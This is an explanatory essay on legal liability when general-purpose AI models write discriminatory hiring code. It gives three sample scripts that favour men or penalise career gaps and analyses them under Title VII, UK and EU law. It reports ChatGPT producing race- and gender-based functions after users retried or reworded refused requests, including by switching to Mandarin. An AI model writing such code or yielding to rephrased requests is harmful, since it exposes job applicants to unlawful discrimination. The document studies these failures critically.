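# Who is responsible when a general-purpose AI model writes discriminatory hiring code

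## How a general-purpose model comes to write a hiring rule

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, drafting letters and writing computer programs. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on models of this kind. People sometimes ask these models for decision code, meaning programs that score, rank, accept or reject people. If an employer runs decision code on job applicants and it marks some of them down for their sex, race or age, several parties may have contributed to the harm, including the company that trained the model, the employee who requested the code, the employer that ran it and sometimes a software seller in between. Legislators wrote most discrimination law before AI models could write such code, and people disagree about which of these parties should be held responsible.

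Recruiters want such code because it can save them time reading résumés. In the programming tutorial *How to Build an AI Résumé Screening Tool*, Shah (2026) puts the number of résumés for one engineering job at 300 to 400 in a week. Reading them at two minutes each takes about eleven hours. Recruiters who wanted software for this used to buy it or wait for the IT department. Now they can make it themselves by "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. *TA tech is having its “vibe coding moment”*, an article in the recruiting newsletter ERE Weekly, dates the phrase to February 2025 and adds that several projects made this way have since collapsed or exposed users to security flaws.

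SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, reported in June 2025 that HR staff with no technical training were making their own tools with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The risks its experts raised were leaked data and breaches of privacy rules. In *How to vibe code your recruiting tech stack*, a post on a software seller's blog, Tsimis (2026) describes a recruiter at an investment firm who went from "not technical" to building her own recruiting workflows with Claude Code, a coding assistant. The example closest to code that makes hiring decisions is in the trade guide *Vibe Coding for Recruiters*, where Recruit2 tells recruiters that in under an hour they can build a tool that sorts applicants into pass and fail.

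These accounts don't include a count of recruiters who rank people with home-made code, and many of the tools described do something less risky. At the web company Netlify, a four-person personnel team with no engineers built a hiring dashboard, a staff survey and an onboarding guide, saving more than $10,000 a year in software costs. None of these tools scores applicants. But a team that can prompt a model to build a hiring dashboard can also prompt it to write a ranking script, which takes less code.

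### One request and three scripts

Suppose a recruiter has 200 applicants for one job and a spreadsheet with a row for each. The columns give years of experience, how many of the required skills the applicant has, the longest gap between jobs in months, and sex, which many US employers ask about on a voluntary form. The recruiter pastes the column headings into a coding assistant and asks for a Python script that ranks the applicants from best to worst, without saying what "best" means.

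A ranking script must turn columns into a number, so the model has to fill in which columns count and by how much. A language model continues the text it is given in ways that its training made likely, and here that text includes a column headed "sex". In *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails* (Alba, 2022), Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, explains that these systems form statistical associations among words on a massive scale and rely on them when they generate new text. The model may well return a script that counts only experience and skills. It may also return one of the following, which are invented but resemble code that researchers have collected.

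The bonus script adds points for being male:

```python
def score(a):
    points = 2 * a["years_experience"] + 5 * a["skills_matched"]
    if a["sex"] == "male":
        points += 5
    return points
```

A woman with six years of experience and four of the required skills scores 32, while a man with the same record scores 37. She would need one more skill or two and a half more years of experience to match his score.

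The law forbids discrimination based on protected traits, such as sex, race, age and disability. Treating a person differently because of a protected trait is called disparate treatment, and the bonus script does this explicitly. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrate what they call code bias with nearly the same function, which gives extra points for gender where grades or skills should count. A 2023 paper, *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, shows a function by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, that rated candidates between the ages of 30 and 50 as the most likely to be employed.

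The gap script leaves sex alone and takes points off for time out of work:

```python
def score(a):
    points = 2 * a["years_experience"] + 5 * a["skills_matched"]
    if a["longest_gap_months"] > 6:
        points -= 10
    return points
```

Women interrupt paid work to bear and raise children more often than men do, so a long gap is a proxy for sex, meaning a seemingly neutral fact that tracks a protected trait. If half of the 200 applicants are women, and 30 of the women and 10 of the men have a gap of more than six months, the deduction applies to 30% of the women and 10% of the men. It lowers each of their scores as much as two missing skills would. In law, a neutral practice has a disparate impact if it falls more heavily on a protected group and is not adequately justified. Whether the gap script qualifies depends on its justification, since an employer might have a real reason to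 want recent practice.

Rules like this one are easy to miss. Sun and colleagues count a program as biased if it treats different values of a sensitive attribute unequally while every other attribute stays constant. The gap script passes this test because changing an applicant's sex without changing the gap leaves the score the same. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, a 2026 study of 343 coding tasks about people, reports a similar difficulty in repairing biased code automatically. Bias about employment status survived every round of repair. The study links this to rules that work through indirect logic, which are harder to correct by analysing the code without running it.

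The trained script contains no rule about anybody. It fits a small statistical model, quite separate from the general-purpose model that wrote the script, to the employer's records of earlier applicants:

```python
columns = ["years_experience", "skills_matched", "is_male"]
model = LogisticRegression().fit(past[columns], past["hired"])
applicants["score"] = model.predict_proba(applicants[columns])[:, 1]
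```

Logistic regression, the method here, estimates the probability *p* that the employer would have hired a given person:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 \cdot \text{experience} + b_2 \cdot \text{skills} + b_3 \cdot \text{male})}}$$

The computer picks the weights *b* that best reproduce the past decisions. If the firm used to hire men over women with equal experience and skills, *b₃* will be positive. A value of 0.7 doubles a man's odds, so if a woman has a 20% chance, a man with the same record has a 33% chance.

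Nobody typed that preference; it arose because the general-purpose model included sex in its list of columns, and the size of the advantage came from the employer's own history. Removing `is_male` from the list would end the direct use of sex, but a column for career gaps, if someone added one, could act as a proxy and bring back part of the old pattern. Current models commonly produce such lists. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, a 2026 study of nine models, found that they included sensitive attributes in 88.3% of cases when writing this type of code.

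### The four parties

The model developer is the company that trains the general-purpose model and offers it to others. A vendor sells employers a finished hiring tool, which may run on someone else's model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the code to make decisions about people, here the employer. The user is the person who asks the model for the code, here the recruiter.

| Party | Knows | Controls | Can inspect |
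|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained the model and how the model does on general tests | Training, refusals, warnings, usage rules | The model, and the conversation if it keeps a copy |
| Vendor (absent from the example) | That its product will screen applicants | The product's design and default settings | Its own code, and often results from many employers |
| Deployer | The job, the applicants, its past hires | Whether to run the script, and what follows from a score | The script, the spreadsheet, and who got an interview |
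| User | What the request was for | The wording, the columns, whether to read the answer | The script, given some ability to read code |

What the developer knows depends partly on the customer's settings. One personnel chief told SHRM that he switches off the option that lets OpenAI use his company's conversations to improve its models, but that whatever his staff type will still be stored on an outside server. A developer may therefore hold the exchange in which its model wrote the bonus script, but it normally can't tell whether the recruiter ran the script on 200 people, rewrote it or threw it away. A student doing an exercise on biased code could also have sent the same request.

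Only the deployer can carry out the simplest check, which is to run the script and compare its results for men and women. This requires no knowledge of the general-purpose model, and it would expose the bonus script and probably the gap script, if somebody thinks to do it. The user may struggle to do more than that, because a recruiter who asked for code they cannot write may not be able to read it either.

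Some coding assistants run on models that other firms trained, so the assistant's maker could be a fifth company. It is not a vendor in the sense used here, because it sells a tool for writing any kind of software and has no hiring product.

### How a script differs from a bought product and from a model's own verdict

Most argument about automated hiring has concerned finished products. Companies increasingly use third-party software to recruit, select and hire, often automatically, according to an article by the law professor Elizabeth Tippett that Das Acevedo (2026) reviews in *AI at Work*. An employer that buys such a product usually cannot see the rule inside it. The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) and found little or no explanation of how they scored CVs. The same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores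 on different attempts.

With the recruiter's script, the employer has the entire rule. One line of the bonus script shows the discrimination, and a person with no training in Python could understand it. The gap script is just as easy to read, but the reader has to ask who tends to have gaps. Reading the trained script is not enough, and someone must print the fitted weights or compare the results by sex. Even when the code is readable, it's possible that no one at the employer has read it. Some users do examine the code, such as the head of talent at Netlify, who spent hours steering models towards the right code and edited parts of it by hand. A recruiter in a hurry may only check that the script runs.

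It also matters that no vendor sold the script. A company that sells screening software knows that its product will judge applicants, can test it before sale, and can make promises about it in a contract. The employer's contract with the model developer covers a general service that other customers use for poems and tax questions. No vendor has tested the script, so unless someone at the firm does, it goes into use untested.

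The recruiter could also paste the résumés into the model and ask which applicants are best, instead of asking it for code. The model then takes part in every decision, and its answers can vary from one run to the next. Kinsky (2026), in *HackerRank open sourced its ATS. My resume scored 90/100*, ran one résumé 100 times through a free screening tool from HackerRank, a company known for coding tests. The scores ranged from 66 to 99. With a cutoff at 85, the same applicant would have failed 65% of the time. The test used only one résumé and a small language model, and larger models may be more consistent. Anyone could read the tool's code, but that did little to explain the scores, because a language model did the grading and the reasons for a score lay inside that model.

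A script like the three above, by contrast, runs without the general-purpose model once the model has written it, and it gives the same row the same score every time. The bonus script gives five points to every man and to no woman, and it leaves a written record of having done so. This makes its discrimination more uniform than that of a language model whose grades shift, and much easier to prove.

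### The scientist function of December 2022

The first widely noticed case of a general-purpose model writing such a rule came within days of ChatGPT's release. On 4 December 2022, Steven Piantadosi, who runs a computation and language laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a series of programs he had got ChatGPT to write (The Intercept, 2022). For one of them, according to The Story Exchange, he had asked for a Python function to judge whether someone would be good at science based on their race and gender. The magazine reports that the code picked only white men, while Alba, reporting for Bloomberg, says it picked White or Asian men.

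Both versions could be right, because ChatGPT's output varied between attempts. Piantadosi, posting as spiantado (2022), wrote that other people sometimes got a variant of his results or even the opposite, but that his results were typical and needed no extra context. When ChatGPT refused, he told it to retry or changed the wording a little. When a reporter at The Intercept asked for a program to spot dangerous air passengers, ChatGPT sometimes responded that the request was discriminatory, but it produced the code after more attempts.

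OpenAI soon changed ChatGPT so that it answered the scientist request by saying that race and gender are not appropriate grounds. Later versions were harder to lead in this way, though not consistently. The 2025 paper *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* reports that ChatGPT refused a similar request about doctors in English but wrote a program when asked in Mandarin.

The dispute over responsibility began that same week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that people give such answers a "thumbs down" to help the system improve. Piantadosi told Alba he was disappointed to see the company leave users to fix the problem, because he thought the remedy lay in the model's design, training data and goals. He told The Intercept that the outputs reflected choices the companies had made. The investor Marc Andreessen had expressed the contrary view on Twitter a day before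 the thread, writing that "AI is a tool for use by people."

Piantadosi's request differed from the recruiter's in a way that matters to both positions. He named race and gender and asked for a judgement based on them, so the model could have recognised the request as one to refuse, and anyone who used the resulting function would have known what it did. The recruiter asked for a ranking, and sex appeared in the conversation as a column heading. If the model returns the script with the bonus, the recruiter may learn of the bonus only by reading the code.

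## How discrimination law treats a rule that uses a trait or a proxy

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main U.S. federal law against discrimination at work. It covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and applies to employers with 15 or more employees. Section 703 (§ 2000e–2 of the U.S. Code) lists the practices it forbids. Under paragraph (a)(1), an employer may not refuse to hire a person "because of" one of these traits. Under paragraph (a)(2), it may not "limit, segregate, or classify" employees or applicants in a way that tends to deprive anyone of job opportunities because of such a trait.

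Courts treat paragraph (a)(1) as the ban on disparate treatment and paragraph (a)(2) as the source of disparate-impact claims. According to *Breaking Dichotomies at the Core of Employment Discrimination Law* (2022), a plaintiff must fit every claim under one theory or the other, and each has its own method of proof and defences. So a rejected applicant who sues over one of the three scripts must first work out which theory applies.

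### A rule that names the trait

Two Supreme Court decisions rule out most of the innocent explanations an employer might offer for the five points in the bonus script. The employer might say, for example, that men have stayed longer at the firm, or that the model added the line and nobody meant any harm.

The Los Angeles water and power department made its 2,000 female employees pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than comparable men, because women live longer on average and so draw more from it. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted the statistics but held that this violated Title VII, because the law protects individuals and many of these women would not live as long as the average man. The Court reasoned that even a true generalisation about a group does not justify disqualifying a person it doesn't fit.

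This matters most for the trained script. The weight *b₃* is a generalisation about men, drawn from the firm's records, and the computer applies it to every man without checking whether it is true of him. The employer might prove that including sex makes the predictions more accurate, but the city lost even though its figures were accurate. Chief Justice Burger, who dissented on this point, thought reliable statistics were acceptable where nobody can tell in advance which individuals will fit them, as with lifespans. That argument is weaker in hiring. Justice Blackmun, who also had doubts about the ruling, contrasted lifespans with job qualifications, which an employer can test.

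In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker sought to protect fetuses by barring women from jobs that exposed them to lead unless they had medical proof that they could not bear children. The Court held that "the absence of a malevolent motive" does not make an explicitly discriminatory policy neutral, and that courts must look at the policy's terms and disregard the reason for it. The only remaining defence was a bona fide occupational qualification, which requires the employer to show that hiring one sex is reasonably necessary to the normal operation of its business. The statute allows this defence for sex, religion and national origin, but not for race. An employer hiring engineers could not plausibly meet this requirement.

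Congress added two provisions in 1991 that make the bonus script even harder to defend. Under paragraph (m), an applicant only has to show that sex was "a motivating factor", even if other factors played a part, so the employer can't defend the formula by showing that it also awards points for experience and skills. If the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway, she still wins a ruling but gets no damages. Paragraph (l) forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests based on sex or race. If a court treated the script's score as the result of such a test, the five points would violate that paragraph too.

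### When nobody has read the code

The Supreme Court has never decided a case about an explicit rule that the employer had not read. The managers in *Manhart* and *Johnson Controls* knew what was in their policies, unlike a recruiter who runs the bonus script without opening it.

The argument for calling this disparate treatment starts from *Johnson Controls*. If a rule's terms decide the question, the employer adopted those terms when it ran the script on real applicants. *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Abercrombie & Fitch Stores* (2015) also supports this view. The clothing chain had rejected Samantha Elauf because her headscarf broke its dress code, and it argued that it could not be liable unless it actually knew she needed a religious exception. The Court disagreed, holding that the disparate-treatment provision contains no knowledge requirement. Treating ignorance as a defence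 would also leave a careful employer that read its code worse off than a careless one.

The same opinion also contains the best argument on the other side. The Court wrote that Title VII "prohibits certain motives, regardless of the state of the actor's knowledge," and an employer that is unaware of the bonus seems to have no motive about sex. In a footnote, the majority also left open whether an employer must at least suspect that a practice is religious before it can discriminate because of it. Justice Alito would have required knowledge. He thought it would be very strange to hold an employer liable if its interviewer had no idea that the applicant was Muslim. *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), on the dismissal of gay and transgender workers, supports the same argument. According to its official summary, an employer violates the law when it "intentionally relies in part" on sex, and the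 recruiter intended only to rely on a script.

The argument for liability looks stronger. The interviewer in Alito's example did not know a fact about the applicant, while the recruiter's firm has every applicant's sex in its own spreadsheet and is unaware only of its own rule. Businesses are normally responsible for the rules they apply, even if they have not read them, but a judge who focuses on motive could decide otherwise. The employer's position would be much weaker once someone opened the file or a rejected applicant complained, because continued use of the rule would then look deliberate.

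An applicant who lost this argument could still bring a disparate-impact claim, since adding five points for being male will lower women's pass rate and no employer could show that the points relate to the job. She would recover less, because federal law allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, which leaves a disparate-impact plaintiff with back pay and court orders. Applicants who cannot see the code face a harder task. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that in July 2024 a judge dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims against Workday, a seller of screening software, but let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent.

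### How the law came to cover neutral rules

The gap script mentions no trait, so unless someone chose the rule to exclude women, an applicant has to rely on disparate impact. That doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a power station in North Carolina where 14 of the 95 employees were Black. Before Title VII took effect, Duke Power had confined Black workers to the labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other departments. From 1955 it also required a high-school education of anyone starting in a department other than labour. On 2 July 1965, the day the law came into force, it added two aptitude tests that new staff had to pass for those jobs. The pass marks were close to the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

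Both requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. White employees hired before the diploma rule continued to perform well and win promotions, which suggested that the work didn't require a diploma. The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose, so the appeals court let the requirements stand. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer can tie them to job performance, and that good intent does not excuse them.

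*The Unfinished Mission of Title VII* (2022) argues that this early case law aimed at economic parity for Black workers, and that the Court lost sight of that aim in *Teamsters* (1977), when it split disparate treatment and disparate impact into separate theories. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made disparate-impact claims harder to win by requiring plaintiffs to disprove the employer's justification. Congress responded in 1991 by writing the doctrine into the statute as section 703(k), as *The Roots of Disparate Impact* describes.

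The doctrine therefore no longer depends on *Griggs* alone. Critics of that ruling, including Morenoff (2026), complain that it cited only one provision of Title VII, in a footnote. The Justice Department criticized the government's reading of the doctrine in a June 2026 opinion, but the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) notes that the opinion binds only the federal enforcement agency and that applicants can still sue.

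A case under section 703(k) proceeds in stages:

1. The applicant identifies a particular employment practice and shows that it causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative practice, with less harmful effects, that the employer refuses to adopt.

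### The numbers for the gap script

Suppose a recruiter runs the gap script on 120 men and 80 women and interviews everyone above a fixed score. Of the men, 48 pass, a selection rate of 40%. Of the women, 20 pass, a rate of 25%. The impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's:

$$\frac{0.25}{0.40} = 0.625$$

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978, set a rule of thumb for such ratios. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the women's rate would have to reach 32% to meet that threshold, so 26 women would have to pass instead of 20.

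The four-fifths rule takes no account of chance, so courts also look at statistical significance. Across both sexes, 68 of the 200 applicants passed, or 34%. If sex made no difference to passing, the gap between the two rates would vary around zero, and its size in standard deviations is:

$$z = \frac{0.40 - 0.25}{\sqrt{0.34 \times 0.66 \times \left(\frac{1}{120} + \frac{1}{80}\right)}} \approx 2.2$$

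A gap at least this wide, in either direction, would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury selection case, the Supreme Court treated differences of more than two or three standard deviations as suspect, and courts have since applied that benchmark in employment cases. The gap script's result is just over two standard deviations.

The two measures can disagree, as these invented applicant pools show:

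| Applicants | Men passing | Women passing | Impact ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 men, 80 women | 40% | 25% | 0.625 | 2.2 |
| 30 men, 20 women | 40% | 25% | 0.625 | 1.1 |
| 12,000 men, 8,000 women | 40% | 36% | 0.90 | 5.7 |

The script fails the four-fifths rule with 50 applicants, even though chance could easily explain the result. It satisfies the rule with 20,000 applicants, even though chance almost certainly cannot explain the gap. A small employer that writes its own screening code may therefore never have enough applicants in one hiring round to support a clear statistical case against it.

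The applicant must also show that the practice she challenges caused the difference. Women in this pool might instead have passed less often because they have fewer years of experience, which the script also counts. This is easy to check in readable code by deleting the deduction, keeping the same cutoff and running the script again. If 50 men and 30 women now pass, the impact ratio rises to 0.90, and the deduction alone has excluded ten women and two men. The effect of one factor is harder to isolate in the trained script because training fits all the weights together, so removing one column and retraining changes the weights on the others. Under Section 703(k), if the applicant shows that the elements of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

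### Why balanced hiring at the end is no defence

The recruiter's employer might notice the imbalance and later make up for it by hiring a larger share of the women it interviews, but this is not a defence under *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). In that case, 329 state employees took a written exam for promotion to supervisor in December 1978. About 54% of the Black candidates passed, compared with nearly 80% of the white candidates. The state then chose from those who passed, promoting about 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white ones.

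Several Black employees who had failed the exam sued, and the state pointed to its final numbers, or "bottom line", in its defense. The Court held, five to four, that these numbers neither blocked the claim nor excused the exam. Section 703(a)(2) protects "any individual", and a person excluded by a faulty test gains nothing when someone else of the same race is promoted. Justice Powell dissented, arguing that disparate impact concerns groups and that a group that did better overall had suffered no impact. He had a point, since plaintiffs prove impact with group statistics. But the majority's rule is the law, and under it the ten women excluded by the career-gap deduction have a claim even if the firm hires as many women as men.

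### Justifying the gap rule and replacing it

The employer may be able to justify the deduction, since someone who has been away from a fast-changing technical job for a year might need retraining. It would need evidence, for instance that people it hired after long gaps performed worse in the same position. Section 703(k) concerns the link between the practice and the job, so the employer could look for this evidence after the model had written the rule. But a recruiter who never chose the six-month threshold or the ten-point penalty will struggle to explain why either number is right.

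If the evidence holds up, the applicant can propose a better rule. A short test would measure current skills directly, where a gap is only weak evidence of them, and a woman who had kept up her skills could show it. The two sides can use the employer's spreadsheet and script to compare how many men and women would pass under different rules, as long as the spreadsheet has the data the new rule needs.

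The employer has to change the rule for everyone, because paragraph (l) forbids offsetting the deduction by giving every woman some points back or setting a lower cutoff for women.

The analysis so far assumes that nobody chose the proxy in order to discriminate. If the recruiter had asked the model for a rule to screen out people likely to take maternity leave, the gap script would be disparate treatment despite its neutral wording. Under section 703(k)(2), business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination. Any surviving copy of the recruiter's conversation with the model would be strong evidence of the motive.

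### Proxies that a computer finds by itself

The hardest case is the trained script after someone replaces the `is_male` column with others, such as career gaps, and the computer rather than a person selects the proxies. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst concluded in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that Title VII may leave much of the resulting discrimination unaddressed.

Their argument depends on the business-necessity defence. A court would ask whether the outcome that the model predicts matters for the job, and then whether the model predicts it well enough. The employer can readily answer the second question, because the computer fitted the model to predict that outcome. But a proxy can also be accurate because of past discrimination. If a firm gave women worse assignments for years, sex and anything correlated with it will predict weaker results there. A more accurate proxy strengthens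 the employer's defence, so the law may excuse a model that passes old disadvantages on to new applicants.

The recruiter's trained script is easier to challenge than this suggests, because it uses the firm's past decisions to estimate whether the firm would have hired a person, not whether the person would do the job well. An employer that trained its script on performance ratings would have a better defence, although the managers who gave the ratings may have held the same prejudices as the people who did the hiring.

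In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argues that the word "classify" in section 703(a)(2) already prohibits what she calls "classification bias". She uses the term for sorting or scoring workers with classification schemes, such as algorithms, in ways that worsen inequality by race, sex or another protected trait. She objects to letting an employer justify a model by its correlation with a job-related outcome, because such models are built to find correlations, which makes the test circular. She would instead require employers to show that the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful, and that errors or biases in the data don't explain its results. She also warns against deleting race and sex from the data, because employers need them to detect bias.

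Kim's account of classification bias suits the trained script better than the usual tests do, but courts may resist it. In *Abercrombie* the Supreme Court described disparate treatment and disparate impact as "the only causes of action under Title VII", which makes it hard to recognize classification bias as a separate claim. Judges could more easily adopt it as a way of applying disparate-impact law to algorithms. Section 703(k) would then govern, and they would have to read Kim's stricter requirements into the terms "job related" and "business necessity".

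### Direct discrimination in the United Kingdom and the European Union

British and EU law draw a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination, with different consequences. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, and with narrow exceptions an employer cannot justify it. Indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact. It occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Most scholars had treated biased algorithms as indirect discrimination, but Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that using some proxies amounts to direct discrimination.

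Courts have treated the use of a criterion that corresponds exactly to a protected trait as direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people swim free once they reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man therefore had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council only wanted to help pensioners. The same year, in *Dekker*, the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct discrimination, since only women can be pregnant.

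The three authors apply this reasoning to a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned. According to press reports, the tool learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. As with pregnancy, the penalty for attending those colleges fell only on women, even though most women had attended neither. On this argument, the penalty is direct discrimination, and its predictive accuracy would not excuse it.

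The gap script would not be direct discrimination, because men have career gaps too, but a version that deducted points only for maternity leave would be. The approach is also less useful against a learned score that combines dozens of weak proxies, none of which matches a trait exactly, and the authors accept that indirect discrimination law still has an important role. The approach does make unread code a smaller problem than in the United States, because direct discrimination of this kind depends on the criterion and requires no discriminatory motive. The bonus script would therefore qualify even if nobody had read it.

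### Age and disability

Title VII does not cover age, but the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects people aged 40 and over. A 58-year-old rejected by the GPT-4 function that favoured candidates between 30 and 50 would therefore have a federal claim, but a rejected 25-year-old would not. The older applicant would have to prove more than a Title VII plaintiff, because the Supreme Court held in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) that age must be the decisive cause, not just one motivating factor. If the script is readable, the applicant could test this by changing the age in his own row and seeing whether the result changes.

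An employer can defend a neutral rule that disadvantages older people more easily than one that disadvantages women. It need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it doesn't have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. In some courts, job applicants cannot bring a disparate-impact claim based on age. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), a 58-year-old applicant sued a medical-products company that had advertised for a lawyer with no more than seven years' experience. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that the age statute's disparate-impact provision protects only existing employees.

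Congress added "or applicants for employment" to section 703(a)(2) of Title VII in 1972, according to the notes to the U.S. Code, but never made the same change to the age statute. A federal court in California has still allowed applicants to bring age-impact claims. Chang reports that Workday is contesting that court's reading, arguing that it relied on deference to a federal agency that courts no longer owe. A script that capped experience at seven years could therefore expose an employer to an age-impact claim from applicants in one part of the country but not in another.

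Disability law depends less on group statistics. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 forbids selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, an individual with a disability, unless they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Suppose an applicant spent eight months out of work for cancer treatment, and the gap script took ten points off her score. If her illness counted as a disability, she could challenge the deduction without showing a pattern across many applicants. Such a pattern would be hard to show, because recruiters' spreadsheets rarely record disabilities. The Act also requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, but only for limitations they know about, as the Court noted in *Abercrombie*. The script records only the length of the gap, so that duty may not arise until she tells the employer about her illness.

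## The view that unequal results alone should not create liability

Some officials and lawyers think an employer who applies one rule to everybody has not discriminated merely because one group does worse under it. They would still punish an employer for treating people differently because of sex or race. But if a recruiter ran the gap script without intending to exclude women, they would say nobody had broken the law.

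The U.S. government now holds a version of this view. Its fullest statement is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had asked the Office whether the statute's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. The Office replied on 9 June 2026 that they were not.

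### The argument from equal protection

The Constitution requires the government to treat people equally regardless of race. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law doesn't violate this requirement just because it burdens one race more than another. The Office of Legal Counsel reads Title VII the same way, as guaranteeing equal treatment but not equal outcomes.

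The Office objects to disparate-impact liability because it expects employers to respond by hiring by race. In its view, nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, so an employer that fears liability for effects alone will track its results by race and adjust its decisions to keep them even. The Office concludes that because the government may not order employers to hire by race, it also may not pressure them to do so with the threat of lawsuits.

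Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to decide which firefighters to consider for promotion. White candidates did better than the others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Firefighters who had done well sued for disparate treatment and won. The Supreme Court held that an employer can take such a step because of race only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and that New Haven had no such basis.

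The Office reads *Ricci* as showing that the doctrine leads employers to discriminate even when they face no real liability. The case could also be read as being about one city that panicked, since the Court thought its fear of liability was unfounded. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution would allow an employer to discriminate to avoid disparate-impact liability, even with strong evidence that it would be liable. Justice Scalia wrote separately that the Court had only postponed "the evil day" when it would have to decide whether disparate impact is compatible with equal protection.

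Title VII's ban on adjusted scores and the ruling in *Teal* already stop an employer from protecting itself with a quota, which weakens the Office's prediction. But an employer could still abandon a sound test for fear of a lawsuit, as New Haven did.

A recruiter could end up in the same position. Suppose the firm runs the gap script, tells 48 men and 20 women they have passed, then notices the imbalance and cancels the list. The men could sue, and at least one federal appeals court has extended the reasoning of *Ricci* to sex discrimination. The firm can avoid this by running the script on old applications before anyone's job depends on it. The majority in *Ricci* said that Title VII lets an employer consider how to make a test fair to everybody before giving it.

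The Office is less permissive and says that even a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If the same rule applied to sex, an employer would take a legal risk by deleting the career-gap deduction so that more women pass, but could safely delete it because it doesn't predict good work. That position is hard to reconcile with section 703(k), which makes employers liable for refusing an alternative with less impact and so implies that they should compare the effects of different rules.

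### A narrower disparate-impact claim

The Office of Legal Counsel argued that courts and agencies must read section 703(k) narrowly to avoid a conflict with the Constitution, but it did not call the section unconstitutional. It took its narrow reading from Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*. Scalia had suggested that disparate impact might survive as "an evidentiary tool" for exposing employers who hide intentional discrimination, in which case an unequal result would matter only as evidence of intent.

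This changes what each side has to show at the three stages of a case:

| Stage | The Office's reading | A claim against the gap script |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | The applicant must name the practice in her complaint and give facts suggesting that it caused the disparity | Difficult for someone who has never seen the script |
| Justification | A reasonable link to a valid business purpose is enough, and common requirements count as job-related unless shown otherwise | A stated preference for recent experience would probably be enough |
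| Alternative | The applicant must prove that another practice works as well and is no more costly or burdensome | A skills test costs money, so the employer could refuse it |

The second stage is the hardest to reconcile with earlier law. The Office presumes that high-school graduation requirements and aptitude tests, among other practices, are job-related, but the Supreme Court struck down both in *Griggs*. The Office attributes that ruling to the facts of the case, arguing that Duke Power's record of segregation and the timing of its tests created a serious risk that it meant to discriminate. That may well be true, but the Court ruled against the company without finding that it meant to discriminate.

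The Office acknowledges that Congress overrode *Wards Cove* on the burden of proof in 1991 and made the employer prove its justification. But if courts presumed that ordinary requirements are job-related and made the applicant rule out innocent explanations, she would again carry much of the burden that Congress removed.

The Office has a better argument in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court decision on the Voting Rights Act. Congress had amended that law too, to cover certain discriminatory results, but the Court held that it imposes liability only where the circumstances support a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. The justices could treat Title VII the same way. In a 2015 housing case, the Court also warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. But the same decision upheld disparate-impact claims under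 the Fair Housing Act, and section 703(k) has never made a disparity enough by itself, because the employer can always justify its practice.

### The dispute over validation studies

The Office also rejects the part of the Uniform Guidelines on how employers should justify a test. When a selection procedure has an adverse impact, the Guidelines call for the employer to validate it by producing evidence that it measures something the job requires. This evidence can come from a criterion-related study, which checks whether scores predict job performance, a content study, which checks whether the test samples the actual tasks, or a construct study, which checks whether the test measures a characteristic that matters for the job.

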